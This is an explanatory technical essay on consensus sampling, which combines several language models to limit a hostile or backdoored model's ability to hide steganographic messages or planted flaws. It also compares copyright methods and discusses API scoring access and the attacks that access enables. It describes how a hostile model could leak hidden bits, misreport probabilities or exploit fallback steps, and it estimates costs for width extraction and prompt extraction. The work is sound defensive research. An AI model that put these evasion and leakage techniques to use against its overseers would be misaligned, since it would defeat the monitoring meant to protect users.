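2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability (average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).
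4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, return no answer.

The table shows two cases with three models, two of which the operator assumes are safe.

| | Ordinary answer | Suspicious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under model A | 1 in a million | 1 |
| Probability under model B | 1.5 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Probability under model C | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |
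| Average of the two smallest | 1.25 in a million | 1.5 in a million |
| Average of all three | 1.5 in a million | about 1/3 |
| Chance of acceptance | 0.83 | 0.0000045 |

Model A always gives the suspicious answer and the other two almost never do, so the algorithm accepts it about once in 220,000 draws. The ordinary answer is improbable under every model, as any long answer is, but the algorithm usually accepts it because the three probabilities are similar.

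The second step needs scoring access to every model. The scheme also assumes that each model's answers follow the probabilities its provider reports. A hostile provider could send an image with a hidden message and report the probability an ordinary model would give it. All the models would then appear to agree, and the algorithm would accept the image. Kalai and colleagues treat false probabilities as outside their analysis, but note that an operator who sees the probabilities of all possible next tokens can check that they add up to one and can generate the answer from them. If the operator picks each token at random according to those probabilities, the provider cannot pick tokens with a secret key. This requires the full output vector at every position, which is much more than scoring access.

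### Why the risk is limited

In any one round, the chance of returning a particular answer is the chance of drawing it multiplied by the chance of accepting it:

(average of all k) × (average of the s smallest) / (average of all k) = average of the s smallest

The chance of drawing the answer cancels out of the chance of returning it. Model A supplies the suspicious answer in a third of all draws, but the algorithm returns it only 1.5 times per million rounds, which is the average of the probabilities that models B and C give it.

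For any answer, the average of the s smallest probabilities can't be higher than the average for any particular group of s models, including the safest s. Adding this up over all unsafe answers shows that the chance of returning one of them in a single round is at most the average risk of the safest s models. With up to R rounds,

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s models)

If the safe models each have a one-in-a-billion chance of giving an unsafe answer, the scheme's chance of giving one in ten attempts is at most one in a hundred million. This holds for every prompt and every set of unsafe answers, so nobody has to define or recognise unsafe answers. The other models can behave in any way, as long as their reported probabilities are genuine.

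If the operator sets s too high, the guarantee can become useless. Suppose s is 2, but two of the three models are hostile and both give probability 1 to the same harmful answer. The two smallest probabilities then average about 0.5, so the algorithm returns the harmful answer in half of all rounds. Setting s to 1 would prevent this because only the smallest probability would count, but a single hostile model could then block every answer by giving zero probability to everything the others might output.

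Kalai and colleagues also limit how much information a hostile model can hide in an answer. They show that the algorithm behaves exactly as if it drew R answers from the safe models alone, then let the hostile models influence only which of these it returned, or whether it returned none. A choice among these R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 2.3 bits per answer when R = 4. The protection weakens with repeated use because the limit applies to each answer separately. A hidden 20-digit number needs 67 bits, so a hostile model would need at least 29 answers to reveal it when R = 4.

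The algorithm will also reject a good answer that only one model could have found. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the model with the cleverest answer could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved. They write that it seemed the most elegant design available at the time but later turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor from the National Security Agency. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) suggested that the approach could be used for superintelligent AI. It would then need several safe models capable of giving the same answers, so it could not make a single exceptional model safe to use.

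### How often it returns no answer

An algorithm that always abstained would be safe but useless. How often consensus sampling abstains depends on how much the safe models' output distributions overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each answer, so identical models have an overlap of 100%. If one model gives "mat", "sofa" and "roof" probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and another gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, the overlap is 50% + 24.5% + 9.0% = 83.5%.

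With three models, two of them safe, the second-smallest probability for any answer is at least as high as the lower of the two safe models' probabilities. This is because only the hostile model's probability can be below both of theirs. The average of the two smallest is at least half the second-smallest, so each round returns an answer with a probability of at least half the overlap. An overlap of 0.2 therefore gives at least a 10% chance of an answer in each round, and

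chance of abstention ≤ 0.9^R

This is at most 35% with ten attempts and just under 1% with 44. But 44 attempts raise the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' average. For larger groups, the proof requires more than half of the models to be safe, but the limit on risk holds without a safe majority or any overlap.

Kalai and colleagues prove that any method that abstains less often than consensus sampling on the same models must allow a higher worst-case multiple of the safe models' risk.

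### Tests with hidden messages

A revised version of the paper adds two small experiments. The first uses strings of 64 random bits instead of a language model. One safe source makes each bit 0 or 1 with equal probability, a second makes each bit 1 with probability 52%, and a hostile source fixes between 1 and 16 of the bits to encode a secret. As expected, consensus sampling suppressed long secrets more strongly than short ones. A random string matches a one-bit secret half the time, so there is little to suppress, but it matches a 16-bit secret only once in 65,536 times.

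The second experiment uses Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as tokens. Kalai and colleagues wrote 30 prompts, such as "a horse running through a meadow", and made up a 20-digit credit card number for each. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third was the same model with a steganography scheme that hid the number in the image. They could decode the full number from all 150 images generated with the scheme.

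Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned an image with a hidden number, whereas picking a source at random would have done so a third of the time.

| Maximum attempts | Abstained | 95% interval | Expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 20–56% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 10–42% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 2–27% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0–12% | 6.25% |

The intervals are wide because there were only 30 prompts. Zero hidden messages in 30 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 12%, although the proven limit is far lower.

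The setup was simple enough that we can calculate the last column without running the experiment. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The hostile source gave probability 1 to its own image and 0 to all others. For an ordinary image, the three probabilities are p, p and 0. The two smallest average p/2 and all three average 2p/3, so the algorithm accepts three-quarters of the ordinary images drawn. Ordinary images make up two-thirds of the draws, so half of all rounds return one. The algorithm almost never accepts the hostile image, because an ordinary model would hardly ever generate it.

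Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, and it mainly shows that the program worked as designed. It doesn't show how often the algorithm would abstain when given two safe models from different developers, which is the main practical uncertainty.

### Long answers and low overlap

Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long answers. They write that *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) found this even for models trained in the same way. But Vyas and colleagues measured the difference between their language models only one token at a time. For two models with 350 million parameters, trained on separate parts of C4, the average difference corresponds to an overlap of about 85% per token. Low overlap on long texts is a reasonable inference from this, but they did not measure it.

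A small difference at each token can add up quickly. Suppose the two models with an overlap of 83.5% differ by the same amount at every position, whatever came before. If we multiply their two probabilities for each possible next token, take the square root of each product and add up the results, we get 0.982. The overlap for a text of n tokens can't be higher than 0.982 to the power n, which is about 16% for 100 tokens and 0.01% for 500. If a hostile third model gave those texts no probability, consensus sampling would need at least 19,000 attempts on average to return one 500-token answer.

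Real models might do better than this because they adapt to the text so far. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two models may prefer different punctuation conventions, but both are likely to continue with whichever one the first half of an answer has used. Overlap should also be higher when there are few reasonable answers, as with yes-or-no questions or requests for a chemical formula.

They suggest several ways to increase overlap but have not tested any of them on language models. A small, less capable model could write every answer, since it is less likely to insert hidden messages, while large models would only supply short hints or check the result. Developers could also train the models to stay close to a shared standard distribution. A third option is to give the same model different safety instructions. This would probably produce high overlap, but any flaw in the underlying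 model would affect every version. Models from unrelated developers are less likely to share a flaw, but they also overlap less.

The operator could instead make the algorithm more lenient by multiplying the chance of acceptance by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. This multiplies the limit on risk by 2^L and allows L more bits of hidden information per answer. An L of about 13 would make up for an overlap of 0.01%. With R = 4, each answer could then leak up to 15 bits, so a hostile model might reveal a 67-bit number in five answers instead of 29.

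### The copyright method it builds on

Vyas and colleagues wanted to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. They compared it with a "safe" model that had never seen a particular work. The model is near access-free if its probability for any output is at most 2^b times the safe model's, where b is a small number of bits. The safe model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long work by chance, so a near access-free model is also very unlikely to reproduce it.

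To build such a model, they split the training data so that each work is in only one half, and train one model on each half. Their CP-Δ algorithm gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose each model recites a different memorised poem half the time, and the two are otherwise identical. Each poem has zero probability under one of the models, so the combined model never recites either. Consensus sampling with s = 1 uses the same rule. Kalai and colleagues extend the rule to larger groups in which some models may be hostile, and allow the algorithm to abstain.

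Calculating the CP-Δ probabilities for every possible long text is hard, so Vyas and colleagues also propose CP-k. It draws a complete output from any model and accepts it only if that model's probability for the output is at most a chosen multiple of each safe model's probability. They tested this on an image model that had memorised two pictures, whose copies made up about 2% of its training data. CP-k rejected 3.5% of the model's images, and none of the 2,000 images the researchers then sampled was a copy.

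For language models, they applied CP-Δ to each token separately. The limit on b averaged 0.228 bits per token for the 350-million-parameter models. If these limits add across tokens, a 500-token text could carry 114 bits of influence from one model's training data. That is small for copyright, since the whole text contains about 1,600 bits. But a hidden credit card number needs only 67 bits, so the method would give no useful protection against steganography.

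*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still allow verbatim copying. The definition covers a single prompt that is independent of the training data, so it gives no guarantee for a user who sends many prompts or bases even one on a work's ideas. Consensus sampling's guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time.

### Adjusting the balance at every token

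Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) found in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* that combining two models one token at a time often fails to prevent copying. The usual method averages the two models' log-probabilities with equal weights at each position. If one model has memorised a passage and assigns each next word a probability near 1, it can dominate the average for the whole passage.

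Their method, CP-Fuse, keeps track of how probable the text so far is under each model. It then chooses the next token from

log p = α log p₁ + β log p₂ + γ

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities, α and β are weights that change at each position, and γ makes the total probability equal one. If the text is much more probable under the first model than under the second, CP-Fuse gives more weight to the second. A memorised passage therefore becomes harder to continue the longer it gets.

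Abad and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on separate sets of 3,000 examples for 50 epochs, so that the models would memorise their data. The table shows the average length, in characters, of passages copied from the first set in the worst 5% of cases.

| Method | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on that set | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
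| Equal weights at each token | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |

CP-Fuse did not noticeably reduce quality. On one set of programming problems, 47% of its solutions passed the tests, compared with 42% and 43% for the two original models.

This makes CP-Fuse practical for long text, unlike consensus sampling so far. But it lacks consensus sampling's limit on hostile models. If one of the two models gave the text so far a very low probability, CP-Fuse would follow that model almost exactly, and a hostile developer could use this to control the answer. The method works for copyright because neither model is hostile and each has memorised different works.

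### Always returning an answer

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2026, first released in December 2025), Cui, Fu and colleagues try to remove the need for abstention. Their Reliable Consensus Sampling starts in the same way. If all R attempts fail, it keeps up to s of the rejected answers, choosing those with the highest chance of acceptance. It adds up the largest k − s probabilities for each of these answers, then returns the one with the highest total.

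With three models and s = 2, that total is the largest of the three probabilities, so this step favours a hostile model that puts all its probability on one answer. In the image experiment with four attempts, the hostile image would be chosen whenever all four failed and at most one of the rejected images came from an ordinary source. This would happen about 3.7% of the time, and consensus sampling would abstain in all of those cases.

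Cui and colleagues' own limit on risk accounts for this by adding a term to the earlier limit. The term is the chance that all R attempts fail multiplied by the chance that the final step picks an unsafe answer. They argue that this term becomes negligible as R grows. But if each round has only a 0.01% chance of producing an answer, 100 attempts will all fail 99% of the time. The guarantee then depends almost entirely on the final step, which has no useful limit on its own risk.

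The unsafe models in the experiments were simulated by altering the probabilities from real models. The paper reports how often the answer came from a safe model and how often there was no answer. The last column, calculated from those two figures, is how often the answer came from an unsafe model.

| Unsafe models | Method | From a safe model | No answer | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
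| In a minority | Consensus sampling | 20.39% | 71.79% | 7.82% |
| In a minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.88% | 0% | 17.12% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.45% | 82.95% | 15.60% |
| Colluding | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.90% | 0% | 32.10% |

Cui and colleagues' method returned an unsafe model's answer about twice as often as consensus sampling did. They present their method as a large improvement in safety because they count every abstention as a failure. When unsafe models were in a minority, 83% of the answers it returned came from safe models, compared with 72% for consensus sampling. Which method is better depends on whether a harmful answer is worse than no answer, as it usually would be for hidden messages and planted vulnerabilities.

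Which model wrote an answer is also an imperfect measure of its harm. Consensus sampling deliberately accepts an untrusted model's answer if the other models could have written it too.

Cui and colleagues add a feedback step that identifies unsafe models with about 90% accuracy in their simulations. When someone later discovers that an answer was unsafe, the system finds the model that gave it the highest probability and stops using that model for similar tasks. This could help with harms that people eventually notice, but they might never notice a well-hidden message.

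The methods also need different probabilities, which affects whether an API with restricted access can support them:

| Method | Probabilities needed | If the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| CP-Δ, token by token | Full output vector from both models at every position | Combines their probabilities |
| CP-k | Probability of a complete output under every model | Draws again until it accepts one |
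| CP-Fuse | Full output vector from both models at every position | Gives more weight to the model that finds the text less likely |
| Consensus sampling | Probability of a complete output under every model | Abstains after R attempts |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | Probability of a complete output under every model | Returns one of the rejected answers |

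## Whether consensus sampling can run on restricted APIs

Consensus sampling works with open models, but it needs the probability of each token in a finished text, which the leading closed models' APIs don't provide. Kalai and colleagues write in the revised version of their paper that generative models "often provide exactly this access". That is true for anyone who runs the model, but API customers have this access only if the provider allows it. OpenAI, where one of the paper's authors works, stopped allowing it in 2023.

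Both sets of experiments so far avoided API restrictions by using open models. Kalai and colleagues used the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* built its simulated models from the Qwen family.

### Scoring another model's answer

In each round, one model writes an answer and every model in the group has to score it. Suppose model A answers "roof" and its API returns a log-probability of −2.408. The operator also needs the log-probabilities that models B and C assign to "roof". But if the operator sends B the same prompt, B writes its own answer, perhaps "mat", and returns a top-k list of alternatives that may or may not include "roof". With longer answers, the lists stop being useful after the first word where B's answer differs from A's, because they then give probabilities for continuing a different text.

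*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that some closed APIs returned log-probabilities only for generated tokens, not for the fixed target texts the researchers wanted to score. They instead asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini yes-or-no questions and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. They still had to drop five GPT-4o mini cases because one of the two words was missing from the returned log-probabilities. The other closed endpoints they tried either rejected the request or returned no usable log-probabilities.

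An operator who wants models from several leading developers would have even fewer options. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned log-probabilities, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not. Hsiao could still get them from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though OpenAI's newer flagship returns none.

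Access to log-probabilities is not much better in the wider market. Chauvin and colleagues requested them from 710 working endpoints on the reselling service OpenRouter, and 164 (23%) returned any. Among the providers that did, Fireworks and Microsoft's Azure gave five per token position, xAI gave eight and the rest gave 20. The survey tested only generated tokens, so the share of endpoints that can score supplied text is probably smaller. Some hosts of open models, including Fireworks, do offer such scoring.

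### Asking for one token at a time

If an API returns top-k log-probabilities, the operator can try to score an answer one token at a time. They send the prompt, ask for one token and look up the answer's first token in the returned list. They then add that token to the text and repeat the process for the next one. With a 200-token answer, three models and four rounds, this takes up to 2,400 calls. It takes about 1,600 if each API returns the log-probabilities of its own model's answer, because the operator then needs scores only from the other two models. With scoring access, the same job would take four calls to write the answers and at most twelve to score them.

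Every call also has to include the prompt and the answer so far. With a 100-token prompt, scoring one answer in pieces uses 39,900 input tokens, compared with 300 in a single pass. At $1 per million tokens, 2,400 calls would cost about 48 cents, which might be acceptable for an important piece of code but not for ordinary chat. The operator already has the whole answer, so they can send the calls in parallel if the provider's rate limits allow.

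The method fails when a token is outside the top k. If each token in an answer had a 1% chance of being missing from another model's list of 20, only 13% of 200-token answers would have a complete score from that model. Logit bias used to solve this by moving the token onto the list, but at OpenAI it no longer changes the returned log-probabilities.

The operator can keep the limit on risk even when tokens are missing from the lists. A missing token's probability must be between zero and that of the last token listed. If the operator uses the lowest possible scores in the numerator of the acceptance formula and the highest possible in the denominator, the algorithm never accepts an answer more often than it should, but it abstains more. With two of three models assumed safe, an answer with missing tokens under two of the models gets two zeros in the numerator, so the algorithm always rejects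 it. At a 1% rate of missing tokens, this would happen to about three-quarters of 200-token answers if tokens went missing from the two lists independently.

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions repeated sampling as a substitute for missing log-probabilities. That may be practical for a single word, but for long answers it takes too many calls and misses most of the unlikely tokens, as it does in membership inference.

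The operator must also make sure the scores match how each model wrote its answers. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a test in which a program made the models answer in a fixed format by removing forbidden tokens at each position and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Because this changed the probabilities, the researchers computed their scores in a separate pass over the prompt and answer, without the restriction.

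Such a mismatch would break consensus sampling's guarantee, because the chance of drawing an answer cancels out only if the scores use the same probabilities as the draw. Temperature causes the same problem. At a temperature of 0.5, the three-token model from the beginning draws "mat" 87% of the time, but an API that ignores temperature in its log-probabilities would report 66.5%. Converting one into the other requires the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary. The simplest solution is to draw at a temperature of 1 without restrictions on the output.

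### Different tokenizers

Different tokenizers cause less trouble here than in distillation. If model A writes "sofa" as one token and model B uses "so" and "fa", the operator can send B the plain text and let B's API split it. The score is then the probability of that split. B could also have produced the word as "s" and "ofa", so its true probability of writing "sofa" is higher than the score. The difference should normally be small, because developers train a model on text that its tokenizer has split in the standard way.

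An extension by Kalai and colleagues makes an exact solution possible. It allows a model to fail to produce an answer in some rounds without weakening the limit on risk, so the operator could treat any answer with a non-standard split into tokens as a failed draw. Each text would then have only one permitted split per model, and its score would match the chance of drawing it. To check the split, the operator needs either the list of tokens from the API or the model's tokenizer.

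Scoring in pieces is more awkward because the operator has to know where B's tokens begin and end, and the API has to continue text that stops mid-word, which a chat interface may not do.

### Hidden reasoning

A reasoning model can reach the same answer in many ways, so the probability of an answer is a sum:

p(answer) = sum over all possible reasoning of p(reasoning) × p(answer after that reasoning)

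Suppose a model's reasoning leads to answer A in 60% of runs and to B in 40%, and the model almost always states the conclusion it reached. The probability of B is 40%, but an estimate from a single run would be near 100% or near zero, depending on that run's reasoning.

If the API could score a chosen answer after each run's reasoning, the operator could average the scores over many runs, and a hundred runs would measure the 40% to within about five percentage points. Long answers are much harder to measure, because their exact wording may be likely after only a tiny fraction of the possible reasoning. The average would then depend on runs the operator would probably never see.

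Treating the reasoning as part of the answer would avoid the sum, but the provider would have to reveal the reasoning and the other models would have to score it. The overlap would also be much smaller. For the pair of models in the previous section whose overlap was at most 0.982 to the power of the number of tokens, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would reduce it to less than one in a quadrillion.

Some OpenAI models return log-probabilities when the caller turns reasoning off. That avoids the sum, but the operator still gets only a top-k list, and the model's answers to difficult questions are probably worse.

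### What full scoring access would reopen

If providers restored scoring access so that customers could run consensus sampling, several of the attacks described earlier would also become easier. The estimates below are calculations based on those attacks, not new experimental results.

An attacker who scores a prompt followed by a single token gets that token's log-probability. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can find a model's width, h, from the logits of slightly more than h tokens after each of slightly more than h prompts. The attacker can choose any tokens, and can use log-probabilities instead of logits by subtracting one token's value from the others. For a width of 4,096, this takes about 16.8 million queries, or $84 at $5 per million. By comparison, it costs $21 if the API offers top-five log-probabilities and logit bias, and $310 if it offers only logit bias. Extracting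 a distorted copy of the whole last layer, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would take about 410 million queries and cost about $2,000.

Returning only a total for each text would not prevent this, because the total for a one-token text is that token's log-probability. An attacker could also score a longer text with and without its last token and subtract the two totals to get that token's log-probability.

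A provider could do better by scoring only complete answers, including the invisible token that ends a reply. Consensus sampling needs only these scores. The score for "roof" would then combine the probability of "roof" with the probability of stopping after it. The stopping probability comes from a different hidden vector for each word the attacker tries, so the rank of the table of scores would no longer reveal the model's width. This should block the simple version of the attack, but it would need testing against more sophisticated ones.

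Returning only a text's total log-probability would not block membership inference. The average loss and Zlib scores can be computed from that total and the text itself, and LiRA uses the same total from the target model and its reference models. Fine-tuned models would be most at risk.

Providers may worry more about distillation. In the earlier example of on-policy distillation, scoring access cut the number of queries by a factor of at least 100. Consensus sampling, like on-policy distillation, has one model score another's text. A customer could therefore include their own student model in the group and collect the scores as training data while appearing to use the safety scheme as intended. If the API returned only a total score for each answer, the student would learn less from each one, but the customer could still use the totals as rewards.

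Scoring access could also expose hidden prompts. The attack by Nazir and colleagues needs the log-probabilities of a fixed set of tokens at each position of a reply, with as many tokens in the set as the model's width. For a width of 4,096, an attacker could collect these log-probabilities for 16 positions with about 65,500 one-token scores, provided the API put the hidden prompt before the attacker's text.

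### Keeping the scores private

An operator could run consensus sampling without giving every customer scoring access, but the limit on risk would still depend on enough of the models being safe.

| Arrangement | What a customer learns about closed models | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open models on the customer's own hardware | Nothing | Nobody else to report probabilities |
| Open model with hints from closed models | Ordinary text replies | Nobody else to report probabilities |
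| One provider combining its own models | Answers and abstentions | The provider |
| Third party with access to every model | Answers and abstentions | The third party |
| Secure hardware | Answers and abstentions | The hardware's maker and those who check the program |
| Rounded, noisy or rate-limited scores | Approximate scores | Every provider to report scores honestly |

Running consensus sampling on **open models** is the only arrangement that already works without anyone's cooperation. The customer computes the probabilities and samples the answers, so a hostile developer can't misreport the probabilities or manipulate the sampling. However, the customer has to run several models and can't use the best closed ones.

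The operator could get round this limit with a method that Kalai and colleagues suggest for increasing overlap, in which a small, trusted model writes the answers using hints from large ones. If the small model is open, the operator can treat the small model with each hint as a separate member of the group and compute every score themselves, so the closed models supply only text. If a closed model's hint contains a hidden instruction to plant a vulnerability, the resulting code should be very unlikely under the other hints, so the algorithm would probably reject it. The bound on risk still holds, but it now depends on how safely the small model behaves with the honest hints. The answers would also be only as good as a small model can write with a little help.

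A company that runs consensus sampling on its own models has all the probabilities and can return only the final answer. This could protect customers if a flaw or hidden behaviour affected one model. It could not protect them from the company itself, because they could not check that it had run the algorithm. Models from one company are also more likely to share a flaw than models from different companies.

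A third party or secure hardware could collect the scores and return only an answer or an abstention. The proof that limits hidden messages also limits what these replies reveal. With four rounds, a customer learns no more from each reply than from four ordinary answers plus a choice that carries at most 2.3 bits. A third party would see every prompt, though, and a provider could still send it false scores. Preventing false scores would require the third party to hold the models' weights and run the models itself, which few companies would accept.

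Secure hardware could make this easier to accept. Some processors can keep a program's data hidden from the computer's owner and certify which program is running. Providers could load their weights into such a system, and everyone could check that the program would release only the final result. They would then have to trust the processor's maker instead of the third party's staff. Running several large models this way could also be slow or expensive.

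Kalai and colleagues propose neither a third party nor secure hardware. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* comes closer by suggesting a blockchain (a shared record that no single party can rewrite), though it leaves the design to future work. Its feedback step works only if providers can't later deny or change the probabilities they reported. A blockchain would hold providers to their original reports but wouldn't show that those reports were true.

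### Rounding, noise and rate limits

A provider might prefer to release scores that are accurate enough for consensus sampling but too rough for an attack. Suppose every reported log-probability for a complete answer is within ε of the true value. In the worst case, this makes the top half of the acceptance formula e^ε times too large and the bottom half e^ε times too small, so

risk ≤ e^(2ε) × R × (average risk of the safest s models)

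Rounding an answer's total log-probability to the nearest whole number gives an ε of 0.5, which multiplies the limit on risk by only 2.7 and allows about 1.4 more bits of hidden information per answer. Rounding each token's log-probability weakens the guarantee much more, because the errors can add up. If the provider rounds to the nearest 0.1, the total for a 200-token answer could be off by 10, which would multiply the limit by 485 million. The errors would usually cancel, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

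Rounding that leaves the guarantee useful does little against membership inference. In the earlier LiRA example, training on a text lowered its loss by 0.1 per token, or 40 in total for a 400-token text. A rounding error of 0.5 would not hide that. Even noise of up to 20 in either direction might not be enough, and it would multiply the limit on risk by e^40. With four rounds, a hostile model could then leak almost 60 bits in one answer, more than enough to encode a 16-digit credit card number.

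Noise is more promising against the width attack, which needs precise values. Carlini and colleagues added noise to the logits of GPT-2, ada and babbage, keeping it fixed for each prompt, and found that more noise led to larger errors in the recovered weights. They also stored the weights of LLaMA 7B in 8 and 4 bits instead of 16, and the attack found the same width with the same number of queries. This is weak evidence about the effect of rounding the scores themselves, because a model with rounded weights still has a last layer of the same width.

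Rate limits could work better here than they do for logit bias. An honest operator running four rounds needs at most four scores per prompt from each provider, while the width attack on a model of width 4,096 needs more than 4,096. A provider could therefore set a very low limit without affecting normal use. But an attacker with about 1,025 accounts could get around a limit of four scores per prompt for each customer, so the provider would again have to track prompts across all its customers. Even then, the limit would not stop membership inference or on-policy distillation, which need only one score per text.

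Providers could stop customers from submitting arbitrary texts by agreeing to score only answers that carry another provider's digital signature, tied to the original prompt. A newspaper could then no longer submit its own article for scoring. It could ask a model to repeat the article and get a signature for the reply, but every model would give that text a high probability because the prompt contained it. Text from the student model in a distillation attack would also lack a signature, unless the student's owner was a participating provider. But consensus sampling is meant for groups that may include a hostile provider, which could sign any text it wanted scored.
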